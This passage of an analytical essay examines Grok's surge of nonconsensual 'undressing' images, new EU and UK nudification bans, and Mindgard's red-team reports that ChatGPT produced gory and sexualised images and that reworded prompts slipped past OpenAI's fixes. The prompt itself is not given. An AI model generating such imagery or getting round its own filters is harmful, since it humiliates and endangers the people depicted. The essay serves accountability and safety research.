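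British ministers also planned to ban "nudification" tools, programs that undress people in photographs. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, asked whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. A ban limited to apps built for undressing would have missed Grok, which produced the largest known surge of such images. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images, but this warning was about images spreading on their platforms.

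The European ban is the clearest attempt to make developers responsible. It applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

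Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, for example abuse detection. This comes close to making safety by design a condition of sale, because a company could break the rule by launching a product, before anyone has used it to hurt somebody.

Regulators still have to decide which safeguards count as adequate. Every filter that has been measured misses something, so a single forbidden image can't show that the safeguards were inadequate. To judge them fairly, a regulator would need failure rates from before launch and a record of how the company responded to problems.

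The wording may also leave out much of what happened on X, because it covers images of a person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities. A fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini can humiliate her but may show neither, and the estimate of 3 million includes many pictures of people in swimwear. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing existing ones vigorously. However, the new ban also applies to developers that have no social network, whereas the Digital Services Act applies to X because it is a very large platform.

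### Mindgard's reports to OpenAI

Before testing Grok, Mindgard had found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. A harmless-looking instruction could produce gory or sexualised images that the user had not specifically requested. The BBC reported the findings in June 2026 without revealing the wording of the instruction. It saw images of a dead young woman covered in blood and a frightened woman tied up and gagged, as well as others showing nudity. The people in the images were AI-generated adults.

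Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the instruction, but they easily got around this. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had introduced additional safeguards "against this type of prompt". The researchers said small changes to the instruction still produced disturbing images. The BBC understood that OpenAI was continuing to add measures to make the model less likely to respond to the instruction with a picture.

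Mindgard had earlier shown that ChatGPT could create nude fakes of real people, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The researchers then showed the BBC a new image they had made another way.

The fixes OpenAI described targeted the request, which may explain why small changes in wording got around them. An output classifier should still have caught at least the nude images. The picture of the gagged woman is harder to detect because she was clothed and the suggestion of sexual violence came from the whole scene. OpenAI may also have improved its checks on finished images, but it gave the BBC no details of such a change.

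OpenAI handled the problem better than xAI, the maker of Grok, in one respect. It answered the BBC and added protections, whereas xAI did not reply when Axios asked about the same technique. But a company with OpenAI's resources should deal properly with a report from professional testers without needing a broadcaster to call first.

ChatGPT's failure also differed from Grok's in January, when users only had to ask for the images they wanted. The images from ChatGPT were obtained by Mindgard's researchers, whose job is to find weaknesses. Individually, these images may have been more disturbing than Grok's, and Axios noted that they looked more realistic than the ones Mindgard later got from Grok. Nobody has estimated how many people outside Mindgard got such images from ChatGPT.

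### Poor design or ordinary upkeep

In *Expert Comment*, a University of Oxford commentary on Grok, Fedorczyk argues that safeguards must be "built in, not bolted on". Vergnolle says Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. On this view, having to fix a product after people have been hurt is a sign that its maker designed it badly.

Others see repair as a normal part of running an AI system. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating AI models, told the BBC it was "a game of cat and mouse", in which the methods for getting past protections improve along with the protections. The BBC also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested in 2025. If every product has such weaknesses, a late repair alone is little evidence about the design. Thorn's framework allows for this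 with a maintain stage, in which companies should keep reassessing models already on offer.

The best evidence for deciding between these views is whether the company could have foreseen the failure, and xAI plainly could have. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that an app for undressing women first appeared around 2019. X dealt with the Swift pictures on its own platform in 2024, so its managers knew that people wanted sexual fakes and how fast they could spread.

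The ChatGPT case is less clear. OpenAI had known since its 2023 tests of DALL·E 3 that harmless prompts could produce forbidden images, but it could hardly have predicted the specific instruction that Mindgard used. It could have prepared for the general problem with strong checks on finished images and a quick way to handle outside reports. The checks failed in this case, and the first reply to Mindgard was automated.

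The harm depends on both how long a repair takes and how many people are using the product in the meantime. At the average rate estimated for Grok, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. X took about ten days from the start of the surge to impose its first restriction, and 16 to ban the edits. It could have switched the new feature off while it worked on a better solution, with little inconvenience to anyone except people who wanted to edit other people's photographs. OpenAI took longer to respond effectively to Mindgard, but probably far fewer people were exploiting the weakness.

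A second failure doesn't prove that the first repair was careless, because skilled testers will nearly always find something. The evidence of carelessness is stronger if the same weakness returns after a small change, as Mindgard reported with ChatGPT, or if the company repairs one version of its product and leaves another open, as xAI did. If each new success takes testers longer than the last, the repairs are working.

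News reports are a biased sample because they rarely cover a well-planned safeguard that prevents a scandal, so they can't show how often good design makes repairs unnecessary. The scale of Grok's failure was also unusually easy to estimate, because Grok posted its images publicly. Nobody outside OpenAI can sample 20,000 pictures from private ChatGPT conversations, so the lack of a similar estimate for ChatGPT is not evidence that it made few such images.

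Even so, the case against xAI is strong. It launched a tool that undressed people in images on request, although this misuse was well known and at least one competitor already blocked the edits that put children at risk. The January restrictions were hardly maintenance, since the feature needed them from its first day. OpenAI's repairs were closer to maintenance, because planning could not plausibly have removed every weakness that a specialist could find. But maintenance also has to be done well, and OpenAI responded more forcefully to the BBC than it had to the people who found the fault.

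Companies could make these judgements easier by publishing a short history of each serious failure, leaving out the prompts that caused it. The history would give the date they first heard of the problem, the date of each repair, an estimate of how many forbidden images users received between those dates, and the results of retests with varied requests.
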